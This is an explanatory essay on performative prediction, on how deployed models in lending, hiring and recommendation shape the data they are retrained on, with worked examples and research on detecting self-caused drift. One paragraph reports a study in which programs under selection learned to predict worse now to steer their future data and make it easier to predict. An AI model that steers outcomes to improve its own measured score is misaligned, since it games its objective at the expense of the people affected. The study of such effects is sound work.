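Their one-variable example is a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70% raises the true chance to 74%, a forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. The arithmetic is the same as for the single fund whose estimate settled at 1.43%.

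For more complicated models, retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. β limits how sharply the slope of the model's error can change when the data or the model changes, and γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Together they limit how much of the difference between two models remains after a round of retraining. The share that remains is 20% in the coin example and 40% among the four lenders.

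Retraining may never settle if a small change in a model can abruptly change the data it is retrained on. Suppose a hospital gives preventive treatment to patients whose predicted chance of relapse is at least 50%. The treatment always works, and everyone without it relapses. If the model predicts that patients will relapse, the hospital treats them and nobody relapses. The retrained model then predicts no relapses, the hospital stops treating people, and they all relapse. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that such discontinuities can quickly destabilise retraining. They are common because lenders and employers often use a fixed cut-off to turn a score into a yes or no.

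Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this by letting a share α of the data come from a source that the deployed model can't influence. This multiplies the feedback by 1 − α, so a loop that would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.2 each round settles if more than a sixth of the data is external. But the model then has to follow the outside world, and retraining on the latest data works badly if that world changes quickly. Outside change can steady a loop and also make it harder to notice. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out that retraining in response to drift may also cause more drift.

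### A stable model can still be wrong

Once all four lenders use the model, it predicts that 10% of the group will default, and 10% do. An accuracy check shows no error, even though the lenders' pricing causes four of those ten percentage points.

The error can also reverse which of two groups looks riskier. Suppose 7% of a second group would default at standard rates, but its members cope better with higher ones, so the four lenders' combined feedback is only 0.2. Its default rate settles at 7 / (1 − 0.2) = 8.75%. The model now rates the first group as riskier, although fewer of its members would default if both groups paid standard rates, and each year's defaults confirm the ranking. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in a simulation of recommendations. Being recommended made a good outcome 20% more likely, and not being recommended made it 20%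 less likely. The model began without bias, but after about 10,000 rounds of retraining its errors had settled at about +0.2 for one group and −0.2 for the other.

Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If outcomes depend at least slightly on something the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video, retraining can find it even when the model's own influence is much stronger. This may require penalizing large predictions, which weakens the feedback. Retraining then ranks the videos correctly but doesn't recover the right level for each. That may be enough for a recommender, but a lender needs the level to price a loan. The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is equally strong for everyone, a limit that Hardt notes and the two groups of borrowers illustrate.

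Hardt also gives a way to measure the feedback from three successive models. If all four lenders start with a prediction of 6%, the next two are 8.4% and 9.36%. The steps are 2.4 and 0.96 points, so the feedback is 0.96 / 2.4 = 0.4, and subtracting 0.4 × 6 from 8.4 recovers the underlying 6%. But suppose a mild recession raises the underlying rate to 7% before the last retraining. The third prediction is then 10.36%, so the feedback appears to be 0.82 and the underlying rate 3.5%. By this calculation, the lenders' pricing causes about two-thirds of the defaults, when it really causes about a third. The method works only if outside conditions stay the same, and a lender investigating drift doesn't know whether they have.

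### Choosing models by their results

The stable forecast in the coin example isn't the one with the smallest error:

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The forecast of 83% is exaggerated, but it lowers the overall error by making the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't lead to this forecast, because each round treats the past tosses as fixed. But a firm that deploys several versions and keeps the one with the lowest error will choose it, even if nobody decided to influence the coin.

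Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, used very simple tasks to test whether programs would learn to change their own data to make it easier to predict. In one task, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the most accurate guess is zero for both. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Programs almost never learned to exploit this under ordinary training. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess less accurately now to make later predictions easier, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of success.

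They also built a simulated news recommender in which showing an article raised interest in similar articles and drove some readers away. Selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tasks but not in the recommender. The researchers designed every task so that programs could influence their own data, so the results don't show how often that opportunity arises in practice. However, companies routinely compare deployed versions and keep the winner, which is a similar kind of selection.

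### Feedback in deployed systems

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get its users to sleep. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late. Between 1 and 5 am, it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of users until each user had been shown one. The campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user saw each day, but Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that these users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign than the control group did. Eight weeks later the difference was still 3.6%.

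Luo and colleagues believe the recommender used the responses to raise its estimates of how much some users liked celebrity videos, and changed their feeds accordingly. Treated users' feeds did contain more celebrity entertainment, games and anime after the campaign, and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect. But the researchers infer the new estimates from the feeds, and users also became more likely to watch what they were shown, so their tastes may have changed too. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 16% more of the treated group than of the control group saw a reminder, which implies that night use nearly doubled among the people the campaign reached.

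The comparison may still miss part of the feedback. If the recommender applied something it learned from the treated users to everyone, the control group's feeds changed too, and the difference between the groups excludes that change. A fund has the same problem when it tests the effect of its own orders in a crowded strategy.

Some deployed systems have weaker feedback than this. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. Position had a detectable but negligible effect on clicks in the men's data and no detectable effect in the women's. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) also found fairly mild feedback in its two practical settings.

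### How similar are deployed models?

The shared effect also depends on how many deployed systems make the same decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from the vendor pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Most of the employers' models were different, but applicants played largely the same online assessment games for each job, and pymetrics reused their results for 330 days.

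Models from different companies can make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. These test results don't show that the models act alike once firms have adapted them, but they fit Ross and colleagues' finding that more capable models made more similar trades.

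Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. A lender that uses a second model to review the first one's decisions may therefore miss the errors that both models make.

How much agreement is too much depends on what you compare it with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Similarly, hiring models may all reject someone who is a poor fit for every job that person applied for. The harm is also disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not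 employers share an algorithm, because an employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere will hire someone further down the list. This is a good reply to the claim that shared models raise unemployment, but it doesn't help someone whom every model ranks last, and lending has no fixed number of loans to give out.

### Evidence that a change came from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the system's data start to drift, the developer may want to claim that the cause is external, because an external change often requires only retraining.

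Ordinary drift alarms can't support that claim. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which an alarm that monitored the incoming data usually detected self-caused drift but could not distinguish it from other drift. An alarm that monitored the model's error rate never detected it, because self-fulfilling predictions don't increase the error and can reduce it. The developer needs several other kinds of evidence.

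The easiest safeguard is a log of what the system did, including the model version, the score, the action and the time. It should also cover refusals and cancelled actions, since the records of completed trades from the flash crash could not show a spoofer's orders. A lender could use such a log to check whether defaults began to rise before it changed any rates. If they did, its pricing didn't start the rise. But a log can't show what would have happened otherwise, and keeping detailed records about people creates a privacy risk. *CORAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts a large video service's recommender and records the measured result of each change. Where the agent has only a before-and-after comparison, it could easily mistake the effect of a school holiday for the effect of its change. An A/B test run in the same week would avoid that mistake.

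A baseline measured before the system had any influence, such as the 6% in the lending example, shows whether the drift had already begun. It must also predate the other lenders' adoption of similar models, or it will reflect their influence, much as the calm of 2006 probably reflected the quantitative funds' own trading. Collecting the baseline may delay deployment, and it becomes a worse guide as the world changes.

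The lender can also make some decisions without the model, for example by charging a random 2% of borrowers the standard rate. If defaults rise only among the other borrowers, the lender's own pricing is a likely cause. This test costs money when the standard rate is too low for the risk, and some safe borrowers pay more than they would under the model. The results are also easy to misread. Before the other three lenders adopted the model, the test group's default rate was 6%. With all four using it, the rate is 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9%, because borrowers in the group still pay the other lenders' higher rates. The lender could wrongly blame the economy for this three-point rise, because it did not use the model to set these borrowers' rates.

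Small random variations in the interest rate are less drastic than a slice and measure how strongly outcomes respond to the lender's own actions. Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for how many people this takes. If the two groups have default rates a and b, each needs about

3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) / (2(a − b)²)

people. To distinguish 9% from 10%, the lender needs about 6,600 borrowers in each group. If it varies rates so gently that the difference is only 0.1 points, it needs nearly 700,000. Even then, a test of this size would find a real effect only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many people. The test also compares averages, so it can miss an effect that harms some people and helps others.

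Comparing towns by their exposure to the model can detect the other lenders' influence, which the slice and the random variations leave out. Suppose only one of the four lenders uses the model in some towns, while all four use it in others. Default rates would settle at 6.7% in the first group and 10% in the second, whereas a real recession should raise defaults in both. But lenders don't choose towns at random. They may have adopted the model first where defaults were already rising, so the towns need to be alike in other ways, as with crowded and uncrowded trades at LTCM.

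To make that comparison, the lender needs to know which models other deployers use, how many decisions those models affect, and when the deployers retrained them. With enough cooperation, all four could charge the same randomly chosen borrowers the standard rate, and the default rate in that group would be close to the true 6%. Competitors have commercial reasons to refuse, and sharing prices or pricing plans could break competition law. A regulator could collect the information instead. Bommasani and colleagues could compare 156 employers only because one vendor gave them access under confidentiality terms, and they still could not see applications screened by other vendors.

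Suppose the lender gathers all of this and finds that a recession has raised the underlying default rate from 6% to 7%. The observed rate will rise from 10% to 11.7%. The recession started the rise, but the four lenders' pricing produced 0.7 of the 1.7 points. A useful safety case would therefore include an upper bound on the share of the change due to feedback. Its uncertainty ranges also have to account for feedback, since *Statistical Inference under Performativity* found that ignoring strong feedback makes such ranges too narrow. When feedback is mild, the correction barely widens them.

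### When everyone has the same alarm

Suppose each lender's monitoring system stops new lending to any group whose default rate passes 11%. This is sensible for one lender acting alone, because most borrowers who need to replace an expiring loan can go to the other three. But the recession raises the rate to 11.7% at all four. They stop lending in the same week, and people who would have managed with a new loan default on the old one. These defaults then seem to confirm that all four lenders were right to stop.

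Funds with similar risk limits did much the same in August 2007, and China's trading halt on 7 January 2016 probably led investors to sell sooner. Automatic retraining can also be risky, because the models would learn from defaults caused by the stop. If all four lenders instead roll back to the same older model, they replace one shared set of decisions with another.

Lenders could reduce the danger by using different thresholds, tightening gradually and agreeing in advance who will keep lending. But if the model has a serious fault, each day of delay may harm people, and a firm would be wrong to leave it running just because others might switch theirs off too. A regulator could more reasonably ask for a plan tested on the assumption that every similar system responds at once.

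### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Markets are unusually easy to study. Exchanges record trades to the second or better, and an order's effect on the price appears almost immediately and then partly fades. In lending, by contrast, a borrower may default years after taking out a loan, when the lender has already retrained its model several times. If the lender refuses the application, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classes such refusals as a separate type of feedback loop, in which earlier predictions decide which data reach the next model.

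The consequences are also harder to undo. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but a lender can't cancel a bankruptcy or give someone back the job they would have had. Even if all four lenders abandon the model, the defaults it caused will remain on people's credit records and may raise their interest rates for years. Switching the system off and waiting for a reversal is thus a much weaker test than in a market. Borrowers and job applicants also often have no alternative, whereas hedge fund investors mostly chose the risk, although members of the pension funds that lost money in 1987 generally did not.

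The problem is easier in some ways for AI systems than for trading models. All buyers of a share affect the same price, so crowding is inherent in a market, whereas one lender's customers may have no loans elsewhere. A rival that correctly estimates the first group's risk at 6% could profitably offer it cheaper loans, which would weaken the loop. Firms with millions of users can randomise decisions person by person, while a fund has only one market to trade in. Some firms can also replay their decisions. Bommasani and colleagues ran every pymetrics model on the applicants' stored game results and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. This showed what the models would have decided, but not how the applicants would have done in the jobs.

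Timing matters more than any of these advantages. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested for self-caused drift by imposing a fixed pattern of predictions, some of them deliberately wrong, and reversing it at intervals to see whether the data followed. The test worked less well when a deployed model was making most of the predictions, and they conclude that it has to run before the feedback loop settles, because after that there is no drift left to detect. A lender that starts investigating after its default rate has been steady at 10% for years can still randomise its prices, but it can no longer record the earlier default rate of 6%.
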